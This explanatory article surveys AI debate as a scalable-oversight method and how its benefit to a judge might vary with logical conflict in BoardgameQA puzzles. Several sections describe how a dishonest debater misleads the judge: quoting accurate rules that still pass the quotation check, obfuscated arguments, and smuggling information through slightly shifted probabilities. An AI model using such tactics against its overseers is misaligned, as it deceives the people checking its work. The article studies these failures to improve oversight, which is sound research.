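# Does AI debate help or hurt a language model judge as logical conflict increases?

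## What AI debate is and what it is compared with

AI debate is a method of supervising AI in which two models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides between them. The judge can be a person or another model, and is usually less able than the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training systems whose work people can no longer check unaided, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. Developers tune language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings are of little use once the raters cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

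In the 2018 version of AI debate, two models see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's case. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this is true in a given setting as a question for experiments, but they also support the method with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. If the claim holds, a debater does best by telling the truth, and the judge can reach answers they could not have found alone.

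Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of arguments for and against each place, only a single line of objections and replies that runs until one side has no answer left. The method depends on debaters good enough to find the line that decides the question.

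Irving and colleagues meant the judge's verdicts to serve as the reward in training. A model trained this way could then answer questions without a debate. Most later experiments instead prompt existing models to debate and measure how often the judge is right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call this a proxy, because the theory's guarantees apply only to debaters that have already trained on the judge's verdicts until their strategies stop changing.

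### One debate, step by step

*AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* (2025), a four-week course project by one person, ran debates on small logic puzzles from the BoardgameQA dataset. In one puzzle, the facts are that an akita swears to a flamingo and a bison persuades a dolphin. There are three rules. If the bison persuades the dolphin, the dolphin hides her cards from the crow. Any animal that swears to the flamingo destroys the crow's wall. If the akita destroys the wall and the dolphin hides her cards, the crow acquires a photo of the poodle. The question is whether the crow acquires the photo. The answer is "proved" (the statement follows), and the other possible answers are "disproved" (its negation follows) and "unknown" (neither does).

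In a debate on this puzzle, the experimenter assigns one debater the answer "proved" and the other "disproved". The project paired each correct answer with a fixed wrong one: "proved" with "disproved", "disproved" with "unknown", and "unknown" with "proved". In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Assigning the answers guarantees a disagreement, but it also makes one model defend something false. The project adapted its procedure from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which recommends giving both debaters the same instructions apart from the assigned answer. A model that knows it has the wrong side tends to concede, and in real use nobody would know which side was wrong.

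The debaters then argue for three rounds. In Khan and colleagues' version, both write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. Their opening cases are therefore independent, and in later rounds they can attack each other's arguments and defend their own. Khan and colleagues limit each argument to 150 words, because model judges tend to favour whoever writes more, and give each debater a private scratchpad that the judge never sees. In the crow puzzle, the debater arguing for "disproved" might claim that nobody destroyed the crow's wall, so there can be no photo. The opponent would then quote the rule about swearing to the flamingo.

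A program checks such quotations. The debater puts the quoted words between markers, and the program looks for them in the source text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labels an exact match as verified and anything else as unverified, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Because the program checks only the wording, a debater can quote the rule about the photo word for word, falsely claim that its conditions do not hold, and still get the verified label.

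After the last round the judge reads the transcript and picks one of the two answers, and the experimenter scores the choice against the known solution. The whole thing then happens again with the debaters' positions swapped. The reason is that models acting as judges often lean towards whichever side stands first, or whichever stands second. Suppose a judge always picks the first debater. With a single run its score depends entirely on where the right answer happened to stand, while over both runs it is right exactly half the time, which is what a judge that ignores the arguments deserves. Khan and colleagues show the judge the same transcript in both orders. Kenton and colleagues, when they tried both orders, generated a new debate for the second one, so there a changed verdict can come from changed arguments as well as from the order. (The project's web tool, *AI Debate Simulator*, lets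 readers set up such debates with models of their own choosing.)

### Direct answer, consultancy and the accuracy difference

A judge that is right after 80 percent of debates may have known 80 percent of the answers beforehand. The simplest comparison is therefore with the same judge's direct answer, given after seeing the question and the possible answers but no arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison within a single session. Each judge picks an answer and states a confidence from 0 to 100, then reads the debate and picks again.

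Even this comparison may be slightly biased against debate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers' tuning favours answering directly, because language models are routinely asked plain questions and seldom asked to judge an argument.

In consultancy, a strong model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may ask it questions. The difference in judge accuracy between debate and consultancy therefore measures what the opponent adds. Experimenters usually run each question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending a wrong one. A judge that always believes the consultant then scores 50 percent, however able the consultant is. Kenton and colleagues used this design and concede that it probably makes consultancy a weak baseline, because it imitates a bad case of training on human ratings in which the raters cannot tell right answers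 from wrong ones.

In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) starts with a model that solves a problem and argues for its own solution, then adds a critic, a second model that says whether the solution is right and gives reasons. Neither model has to argue against its own assessment. Comparing the setups with and without the critic isolates what the critic contributes.

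Debate can beat consultancy and still be useless. If a judge scores 60 percent alone, 50 percent with a consultant and 56 percent after a debate, opposition has added six points, and the judge would have done better with no help from anyone. Whether debate helps is a question about the accuracy difference:

Δ = D − B

where D is the judge's accuracy after debate and B, the baseline, is the accuracy of its direct answers. Take 200 questions (the figures are invented). The judge answers 120 of them correctly on its own, so B is 60 percent. After the debates it corrects 32 of its 80 wrong answers and abandons 12 of its 120 right ones. It now has 140 right, D is 70 percent, and Δ is +10 percentage points.

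The same sum in general form shows how much depends on the baseline. If c is the share of wrong answers that debate corrects, and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then

Δ = (1 − B) × c − B × s

In the example, c is 40 percent and s is 10 percent. If both shares stay the same and the judge's baseline is 80 percent, debate corrects 16 answers and spoils 16, so Δ is zero. At a baseline of 90 percent, it corrects 8 and spoils 18, so Δ is −5 points. Debates with the same c and s can therefore help a weak judge and harm a strong one, because the strong judge starts with fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil. In practice, c and s will differ between real judges. A stronger judge may also be harder to mislead, which would lower s.

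Δ is a fair comparison only if both accuracies come from the same set of options. A judge that guesses at random is right half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. If the debate setup removes a wrong option before the arguments begin, part of Δ comes from having fewer options rather than from the arguments.

### Debate without a judge

Researchers also use "debate" for another technique, multi-agent debate, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and either converge or take a majority vote. There is no separate judge, and no model is assigned to defend a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two techniques. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* does too, contrasting models that converge on an answer with models that try to convince a judge.

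The aims also differ. Multi-agent debate is meant to improve the group's answer, so the natural comparison is with a single model or a plain vote among the same number of independent answers. Debate before a judge is meant to let a weaker party check stronger ones. Whether a group of models improves its own answers is therefore weak evidence about whether a weak judge could follow two strong debaters with opposite aims.

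### Knowing more and reasoning better

A judge needs debaters only if they are better than the judge at something. Irving asked in Quanta Magazine, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" Researchers have answered this in two quite different ways in their experiments.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues could not easily find models more capable than a human judge, so they suggested showing the debaters something the judge cannot see, which they describe as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In one of their games, both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge sees nothing. The debaters may say what they like about the picture, but each can reveal only one pixel. Khan and colleagues applied the idea to text. Their debaters read a science-fiction story, and the judge gets only the question, the two possible answers and the debate, including its verified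 quotations. This creates an information gap between the debaters and the judge, even if they are equally capable.

In a capability gap, everyone sees the same problem, but the debaters are more capable than the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this with weaker models as judges, using mathematics, logic and science questions with no hidden article. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters and chose judges that rank below it on standard benchmarks. They acknowledge that this is a limited measure of the gap. A benchmark ranking mixes knowledge, reasoning and persuasiveness, whereas hiding a story from the judge varies only the information the judge can see. There is no capability or information gap when the same model fills all three roles and sees the same material in each.

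Across an information gap, debate can help by giving the judge evidence, such as a verified quotation from a story it has not read. Without the story, the judge's direct answer may be little better than a guess. These experiments also allow an upper comparison, in which the judge reads the story. Across a capability gap, the judge already has everything the debaters could quote. In the crow puzzle, for example, it has all three rules but may be unable to combine them in the right order, so the debaters have to help it reason. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge with the same knowledge as the debaters can also ignore the transcript and rely on its own view. A large Δ across an information gap is therefore weak evidence about how debate affects judges on puzzles in which nothing is hidden.

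### The two questions

Logical conflict means that two rules in a problem support contradictory conclusions and a stated preference determines which rule wins. The crow puzzle has no such conflicts, but other puzzles have several. One question is whether Δ, the benefit of debate, grows or shrinks as conflict increases. Accuracy after debate can't answer this by itself, because it can fall while Δ rises. Suppose a judge scores 70 percent alone and 72 percent after debate on puzzles with little conflict, and 50 percent alone and 60 percent after debate on puzzles with a lot of it. Its accuracy after debate is 12 points lower on the high-conflict puzzles, but Δ is 10 points instead of 2.

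The other question is whether Δ grows or shrinks as the capability gap widens. An experimenter can widen the gap by using stronger debaters or a weaker judge. With stronger debaters, the judge's direct answers don't change, so any change in Δ comes from the debates. A weaker judge has a lower baseline, which leaves more errors to correct, but it may also be worse at following the arguments that would correct them. Kenton and colleagues did both. Their main experiment used several judges with one pair of strong debaters, and another used several debaters with the same judge.

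## Logical conflict and how it is measured

Testing whether debate helps more or less as conflict grows requires problems in which the experimenter can set the amount of conflict. *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) uses a program to generate such problems, including the crow puzzle. Each problem is a question about a defeasible theory, which consists of facts, rules, and preferences that each give one rule priority over another.

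### Facts, rules and preferences

In the standard example, the only fact is that Tweety is a penguin. Rule 1 is that penguins are birds, rule 2 is that birds fly, and rule 3 is that penguins do not fly. Rules 1 and 2 together lead to the conclusion that Tweety flies, but rule 3 leads to the opposite conclusion. The example's one preference gives rule 3 priority over rule 2, so the answer is that Tweety does not fly.

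Here, unlike in ordinary deductive logic, a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird should conclude from rule 2 that Tweety flies, but should drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Two assumptions ensure that every question has exactly one right answer out of "proved", "disproved" and "unknown". The first is that facts never contradict one another and always override anything derived from rules. The second is that whenever two rules conflict, a preference determines which one applies.

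A rule applies only if all its conditions follow from the theory. In one example, a frog has 81 dollars, a lion 48 and a dog 3. Under rule 1, the frog builds a power plant near the cat's fields if it has more money than the lion and the dog combined. Under rule 2, which has priority, anything that attacks the cat's fields does not build there. The lion and the dog have 51 dollars combined, so rule 1 applies. Nothing in the problem shows that the frog attacks the fields, so rule 2 does not apply, despite its priority, and the answer is "proved". If the frog had only 50 dollars, rule 1 would not apply either, and the answer would be "unknown".

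The penguin and the frog are examples of two different types of conflict. Suppose one rule leads from A to z, and another leads from B to not-z. There are two ways for z to be the right answer:

- Type 1: the rule for z has priority, and A follows from the theory. Whether B also follows makes no difference.
- Type 2: the rule against z has priority, but B does not follow from the theory. A does, so the weaker rule stands.

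With z as "Tweety does not fly", the penguin is Type 1. The frog is Type 2.

Type 2 conflicts should be harder than Type 1 conflicts. A solver who has established A can ignore the other rule in a Type 1 conflict, but in a Type 2 conflict must also show that B has no proof, which means checking every fact and rule that might lead to it. Kazemi and colleagues generated three datasets with different mixtures of the two types, and their models did slightly better on the one they describe as mostly Type 1. This is weak support, because the difference was small and their description of the mixtures contradicts their algorithm. They write that a Type 1 probability of 0.2 gives mostly Type 1 conflicts, but in the algorithm it gives mostly Type 2.

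In a Type 2 conflict, only one of the two rules ever applies, so "conflict" in this dataset means that the problem contains two rules with opposite conclusions, whether or not the conditions of both are met.

### How the program builds a problem

The program takes as input the statement to be made provable, q, and a depth d, the number of reasoning steps from the facts to the answer. It works backwards from q.

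1. If d is 0, the program adds q to the facts and stops.
2. Otherwise it picks a rule whose conclusion is q and adds it to the rules. The conditions of this rule go on a list of statements still to be established.
3. It flips a biased coin that comes up "conflict" with probability p. If it does, the program adds a second rule, whose conclusion is the opposite of q.
4. If there is a conflict, another coin decides its type. For Type 1, the program gives the first rule priority and puts some or all of the second rule's conditions on the list. For Type 2, it gives the second rule priority and puts all but one of that rule's conditions on the list. The missing condition ensures that the second rule cannot apply.
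5. It repeats the procedure for every statement on the list, with d reduced by one.

In Kazemi and colleagues' worked example, the statement is "the dog attacks the cat" and the depth is 1. The program picks the rule that anything that unites with the lion attacks the cat. The coin comes up "conflict", so the program adds a second rule, that the dog does not attack the cat if it respects the cat. The other coin gives Type 2, so the program gives the second rule priority and drops its only condition from the list. That leaves "the dog unites with the lion", which becomes a fact because the depth is now 0. The finished problem has one fact, two rules and one preference, and the answer is "proved" because nothing shows that the dog respects the cat.

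For a "disproved" problem, the program negates the question. For an "unknown" one, it makes random changes, such as replacing a fact, altering a rule or reversing a preference, until a separate solver finds that neither the statement nor its negation follows. Templates then turn the symbols into English. Another coin flip decides whether a problem leaves out some background knowledge. For instance, the text may say the dog is in Montreal while the rule is about dogs in Canada, without saying that Montreal is in Canada.

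### What the four conflict levels contain

Kazemi and colleagues set p to 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and called the resulting datasets NoConflict, LowConflict, MediumConflict and HighConflict. All of them have depth 2. The level is a probability, so it does not fix the number of conflicts in any single problem. If deriving the answer takes n steps, each with its own coin, the chance that a problem contains no conflict at all is

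(1 − p)ⁿ

For n = 2, 64 percent of low-conflict problems and 4 percent of high-conflict problems have no conflict. A depth of 2 can also involve more than two steps, because a rule with two conditions needs a derivation for each. The crow puzzle takes three steps, one for the wall, one for the cards, and one to combine them. With three steps, 51 percent of low-conflict problems and 0.8 percent of high-conflict problems have no conflict. Comparing the two levels therefore mostly compares problems that have few conflicts, often none, with problems that have several.

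Conflicts also make a problem longer. Each one adds a rule and a preference, and usually further statements that need rules and facts of their own. In a simplified case with depth 2, where every rule has two conditions and every conflict is Type 2, the top step uses 1 + p rules on average and leaves 2 + p statements to derive. Deriving each of those statements takes another 1 + p rules and 2 + p facts on average. The whole problem therefore averages (1 + p)(3 + p) rules and (2 + p)² facts.

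| Conflict level | p | No conflict in 2 steps | No conflict in 3 steps | Average rules | Average facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 100% | 100% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Low | 0.2 | 64% | 51% | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 25% | 12.5% | 5.3 | 6.3 |
| High | 0.8 | 4% | 0.8% | 6.8 | 7.8 |

In this simplified case, a high-conflict problem has nearly 80 percent more rules than a low-conflict one. The real generator mixes rule shapes and conflict types, so the exact figures will differ, but high-conflict problems will still have more rules. The two samples in *AI Debate for Defeasible Reasoning* fit this pattern. The low-conflict sample, a puzzle about a crow, has two facts, three rules and no preferences, while the high-conflict sample, about a mermaid and a llama, has seven facts, six rules and two preferences.

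The mermaid problem also depends on background knowledge, such as that Ankara is in Turkey, and the project describes this as a feature of high-conflict problems. In the generator, a separate probability controls whether a needed piece of knowledge is left out, and Kazemi and colleagues kept it the same at all four levels. But a problem with more branches has more places where knowledge can be left out, so high-conflict problems probably need more outside knowledge on average. If a judge does worse on them, the cause could be the contradictions, the extra text, the extra knowledge, or a combination. The generator can also add irrelevant facts and rules, so an experimenter could pad the low-conflict problems to the same length, though the four standard datasets do not do this.

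### The liger and the goat

One high-conflict problem from the project shows what the reasoning involves. The question is whether a liger suspects the truthfulness of a goat. There are four facts. A beetle captures the badger's king and tears down the fish's castle. A pelican has a hot chocolate and has invented a time machine. The rules, in shortened form, are:

1. An animal that tears down the fish's castle and captures the badger's king wants to see the bear.
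2. If the pelican has invented a time machine, it swears to the liger.
3. The liger never suspects the goat if two things hold: the pelican swears to the liger, and the songbird does not hug the liger.
4. If the pelican has a sharp object, it swears to the liger.
5. If any animal suspects the dalmatian, the pelican does not swear to the liger.
6. If any animal wants to see the bear, the liger suspects the goat.

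Rule 3 has priority over rule 6, and rule 5 has priority over rules 2 and 4.

The beetle meets both conditions of rule 1, so it wants to see the bear. By rule 6, the liger therefore suspects the goat. Rule 3 has the opposite conclusion and takes priority over rule 6, so the answer depends on whether rule 3's two conditions hold.

One of rule 3's two conditions is that the pelican swears to the liger. Rule 2 establishes this because the pelican has invented a time machine. Rule 4 does not, since a hot chocolate is not sharp. Rule 5 would override rule 2 if some animal suspected the dalmatian, but no fact or rule shows that any animal does, so the condition is met.

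The other condition is that the songbird does not hug the liger. The songbird appears nowhere else in the problem, so no fact or rule establishes this, and rule 3 does not apply. Rule 6's conclusion therefore holds, and the answer is "proved". The problem contains two Type 2 conflicts, rule 3 against rule 6 and rule 5 against rule 2. In both, the rule with priority does not apply because one of its conditions is not established.

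Small additions can change the answer. Adding the fact that the songbird does not hug the liger would make rule 3 apply, and the answer would be "disproved". If some animal also suspected the dalmatian, rule 5 would apply and the pelican would no longer swear to the liger. Rule 3 would then fail again, and the answer would return to "proved".

It also depends on a rule that many readers would not guess: BoardgameQA's solver requires a proof of negative conditions as well as positive ones. In everyday reasoning, and in many databases, anything unmentioned counts as false. On that reading, the songbird does not hug the liger, rule 3 applies, and the answer is "disproved". The problem text printed by the project does not include the solver's rule, and the two judges whose verdicts the project reproduces disagreed about the answer.

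The mermaid problem has the same trap, and the project's explanation of it appears to be wrong for that reason. The question is whether the mermaid reveals a secret to the llama. One rule implies that she does not, and its condition holds because a dove in Ankara takes over the mouse's emperor. A higher-priority rule implies that she does, so the project gives the answer as "proved". But that rule also requires the mermaid to negotiate a deal with the woodpecker, and nothing in the printed problem shows that she does. By the dataset's convention, the lower-priority rule therefore stands, and the answer to the printed question is "disproved". The error may affect only this illustration, since the dataset comes with its own labels.

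### How well models answer without a debate

The first four models that Kazemi and colleagues tested, in 2023, all did badly, and did worse at each higher level of conflict. They ranged from BERT, a small model that the researchers trained on the puzzles, to Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and got three worked examples in its prompt. BERT scored above chance at the no-conflict and low levels and close to chance at the medium and high levels. When the researchers kept only the problems with the answer "proved" or "disproved", the general pattern of results across depths was similar, so the fall was not simply a problem with the answer "unknown".

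Correct answers often came with wrong proofs. For each model, the researchers checked by hand 50 proofs from problems where the final label was right. PaLM 540B was fairly good at selecting the relevant rules but poor at resolving conflicts between them. On one problem it correctly answered "proved", but it applied a rule after establishing only one of its two conditions, then cited a conflict between two rules that did not conflict. In another case, a smaller version of PaLM set aside a rule with priority because it claimed that one of the rule's conditions had no proof, although the problem supplied one. With three possible labels, bad reasoning will still reach the right one fairly often, so accuracy alone overstates how well a model, or a judge, handles conflict.

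Two years later, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) used the same generator to make harder problems, with depths of 6, 7 and 8, for *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. They added a sentence to the prompt explaining that a rule applies only if all its conditions have a proof, which removes the ambiguity about the songbird. Chance is 33.3 percent, and GPT-4o scored 41.0 percent. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, o3-mini scored 53.0 percent at its high reasoning setting and DeepSeek R1 scored 75.5 percent. By comparison, GPT-4o scored 60.0 percent when answering directly on the course project's mixture of low- and high-conflict problems, where Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 45.8 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 69.2 percent.

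Most of the models that the 2025 team checked for overuse of "unknown" gave that answer far too often. It was correct for a third of the problems, but GPT-4o gave it for 82.4 percent of them, o3-mini for 65.5 percent and R1 for 39.7 percent. GPT-4o could therefore have scored at most about 51 percent, by getting right the third of problems whose answer was "unknown" and the 17.6 percent for which it gave another answer. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the models fail to find proofs that exist. In 2023 the models sometimes made the opposite error. One tuned version of PaLM recognised 268 of roughly 333 "unknown" problems at depth 1 and only 2 at depth 2, because it produced a proof whether or not one existed. The 2025 scores are evidence about long chains of reasoning more than about conflict, since the team varied depth and did not report results by conflict level.

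By 2026 the original BoardgameQA dataset had become easy, even for small models. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters that reasons before it answers. It got 92.8 percent of the 15,000 test problems right. Accuracy still fell as conflict rose, from 96.9 percent with no conflict to 95.7 percent at the low level and 91.5 percent at the high level, so the error rate roughly doubled between low and high. Depth made more difference, with accuracy falling from 96.0 percent at depth 1 to 88.9 percent at depth 3. BoardgameQA has been public since 2023, so training on similar puzzles may account for part of these scores.

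For a judge with this baseline, Δ on the high-conflict problems could be at most 8.5 points. The course project's judges started from much lower baselines, so repeating the project with current models would require harder problems to leave similar room for improvement.

Deveci and colleagues built such problems in ArgGYM, a set of twelve tasks in which models work with arguments, counter-arguments and priorities written in symbols, and a program checks the results. The tasks include finding out why a claim fails, predicting what a new fact would change, and adding a rule that defeats a given conclusion. An answer counts only if all of it is right. The best of the 18 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting, solved 82.4 percent of the problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0 percent, and Qwen3.5-4B, despite its success on BoardgameQA, solved 22.4 percent. The team tested no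 Claude models and none of OpenAI's proprietary GPT models.

Priorities can be applied by comparing the last uncertain rule in each of two opposing arguments or by comparing the arguments' weakest parts, and the choice mattered a good deal. On an ArgGYM task where the model must identify which of several claims stand once all the arguments are in, Gemini 3.8 Flash got 96.7 percent of problems completely right under the last-rule convention and 26.7 percent under the weakest-part convention. Each figure rests on 60 problems, and the two sets were generated separately, so the problems themselves may account for some of the difference. ArgGYM's fifteen levels of difficulty do not isolate conflict any better than BoardgameQA's four, because higher levels can have longer derivations, more branches, more opposing arguments and more distractors all at once.

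## Why conflict could make debate more useful, or less

Each conflict gives the judge more rules to read and another chance to make a mistake. A debate could spare the judge most of that work, because the debaters search the rules and the judge only decides the point they still disagree on. It could also make the judge less accurate, because each conflict gives the debater with the wrong answer another real rule to quote.

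### One line through a large tree

In their complexity argument, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast program, H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Alone, such a program can solve the problems in the class P. If a model proposes a solution x and the program only checks it, the range widens to NP, which includes many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With an opponent who can reply y, Alice wins on question q only if she has some x that survives every possible reply:

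∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds a "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). She states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 20 splits, one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and subtraction and one primality test instead of about a million.

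The argument assumes optimal play. Bob must know which half is false, so he must be able to count the primes himself, and the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem also assumes that the program H never misapplies its own test. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 on judges whose systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win.

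How much must the judge read? Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits of the question and transcript that a judge has to look at, which they call queries. In their main technique, cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a computation of s elementary steps, the cost is at most

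log₂ s + 3

The logarithm is the number of queries needed to read which step Bob named, and the other three queries read the step's output and its two inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate around 20 queries for an input of a million bits. By their formula, a computation of a trillion steps would need about 43. They too assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, and they leave open what happens without it.

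Even if a high-conflict problem takes nearly twice as many steps as a low-conflict one, the judge needs less than one extra query, which is encouraging for using debate on high-conflict problems.

These puzzles are far easier than the problems the theorem covers, since each fits on a page and an ordinary program can solve it. But the difference between checking a whole tree and checking one line through it still applies. In the simplified puzzles of the previous section, a problem of depth d has (2 + p)ᵈ facts on average. From low to high conflict, that number rises from 4.8 to 7.8 at depth 2, but from 113 to 482 at depth 6. A line from the answer down to a fact passes through d levels whether conflict is low or high, so debate should save the judge more work as conflict rises, and much more in deep puzzles than in the standard ones.

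### A dialogue game with four rules

Argumentation theory has a similar game for rules that conflict. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung described arguments only by which ones attack which others. A set of arguments defends a claim if it contains an answer to every attack on that claim. In 1997 Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor used this idea to build a two-player game for rules with priorities. One player, the defender, argues for a claim, the opponent replies with an argument that defeats the defender's, and they alternate until one of them has no reply. The defender may not repeat an argument. The claim stands if the defender can win whatever the opponent does, so the test alternates "there is" and "for all" in the same way as the complexity argument.

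Consider a puzzle about whether a museum opens today. The facts are that today is a weekday, the union has called a strike, and a court has banned the strike. The rules are:

1. If today is a weekday, the museum opens.
2. If the staff are on strike, the museum does not open.
3. If the union has called a strike, the staff are on strike.
4. If a court has banned the strike, the staff are not on strike.

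Rule 2 has priority over rule 1, and rule 4 has priority over rule 3.

Alice argues that rule 1 means the museum opens. Bob replies that rule 2 has priority and applies because the staff are on strike, which follows from rule 3 because the union called them out. Alice answers that rule 4 has priority over rule 3 because a court has banned the strike. Bob has no rule left to use against her, so he can only deny that a court banned the strike, and the judge looks for that one line among the facts. If it is there, the answer is "proved". If it isn't, rule 3 stands, rule 2 applies, and the answer is "disproved".

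After the debate, the judge only has to check one premise, whereas a judge working alone would have to find the same chain among four rules, three facts and two preferences. Checking one premise is enough only if Bob chose his best attack and neither player left a false move unchallenged. For example, Bob could have disputed that today is a weekday, but the judge never sees that branch and has to trust that he would have tried it if it had been any good.

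Debate should help most in Type 2 conflicts, where a judge working alone has to search the whole problem to be sure that the preferred rule fails. In a debate, Alice can challenge Bob to prove the missing condition. If Bob is competent and wants to win, his failure to prove it is good evidence that no proof exists.

### True rules in a false argument

Now suppose the union has not called a strike. Bob can still quote rule 2 and the preference that puts it above rule 1. Both quotations are accurate and would pass the quotation check, but his argument relies on the false, unstated assumption that rule 2 applies. A judge that takes "has priority" to mean "wins" will side with him.

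Bob would have had no such rule to quote in a puzzle with no conflicts or distractors. In the simplified depth-2 puzzles, whose main derivation has three steps, he has an average of 0.6 rival rules to choose from at low conflict and 2.4 at high conflict.

Barnes and Christiano encountered the same trick in 2020 when they ran debates between people (*Debate update*). A dishonest debater would make several claims that were each correct but together suggested something false. The rules required the honest debater to pick one claim to dispute, even though all of them were correct. Their remedy was to let the debaters also argue about which answer the claims supported. Alice can already do this in an ordinary free-text debate by pointing out that nobody has called a strike, so the harm depends on whether the judge understands why that defeats a rule with priority.

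A debater can also use accurate statements to tell the judge about matters outside the debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a debate in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and loses only if the judge finds one of them too far off. The debater can shift each probability slightly and still win. Over many rounds, the judge can learn a good deal from these shifts about something the debate was not supposed to settle. This result concerns what else a judge learns when its verdict is right, so it is weaker evidence that conflict will make verdicts wrong.

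Debaters assigned "unknown" have to argue that neither the statement nor its negation can be proved, and no line in the problem can be quoted to show this. They can only rebut what the opponent offers. An opponent defending "proved" can offer a chain of real rules with one unsupported condition, and more conflicts provide more material for such chains. The "unknown" side may seem to have no case to a judge that gives weight to quotations.

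Longer exchanges also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who checks a single model's claim over several rounds and sometimes gets a check wrong. More rounds make a false claim less likely to pass, but a true claim also has to pass every round. If a true claim has a 95 percent chance of passing each round, it passes all three rounds 86 percent of the time and all seven rounds 70 percent of the time. The setup has no opposing debater to point out a mistaken check.

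### Obfuscated arguments

So far we have assumed that the honest debater knows where the opponent's argument goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that this is often untrue in debates about physics problems. The dishonest debater could build a long argument whose conclusion both debaters knew was false, but neither could say which step was wrong. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Splitting the ranges further does not help, because almost every small range contains no factor. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn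 to distrust this particular argument, and they offer it only as a simple illustration.

Their general method doesn't need cryptography. The dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then supports that claim in the same way, and so on many times. Eventually the debater reaches either a true claim, which is easy to defend, or a collection of false assumptions from which almost anything follows.

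Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one, which already had about 30 claims, and the widest disagreement about any end point was whether it was roughly 100 percent or 96 percent likely to be true. A judge can hardly tell those probabilities apart for a single claim. But if 30 claims each had an independent 96 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 29 percent.

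In puzzles with conflicting rules, this problem probably matters little at depth 2 if the debaters are able, because they can check every step and write out the whole derivation. It is more of a threat in deep puzzles, or when the debaters are no better at the puzzles than the judge. An honest debater who can't keep track of the rules can say only that the other side's argument must contain an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about any correct argument.

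### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) address the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by no longer asking the honest debater to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each subclaim is. Alice must then show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Bob gives a probability that the main claim is true. Alice gets a first payment that depends on how well her answer agrees with it.
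2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. The protocol works out what these imply for the main claim and compares that with Bob's earlier figure. Alice bets on whether the earlier figure was too high or too low, and wins or loses in proportion to the gap.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the procedure repeats with it. The stakes rise each round.
5. In the last round, the judge's own verdict takes the place of Bob's estimates.

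Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent probability of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If she does this again, he is off by about one point in the next round. She can't win much by betting against him, so most of her total reward has to come from the initial reward. Bob's first estimates are accurate enough on average that she earns more of that initial reward by answering correctly.

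This requires extra computation from Bob. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he needs only a bounded multiple of Alice's computation, but that multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. For ten subclaims the factor is about a billion, so q has to stay small.

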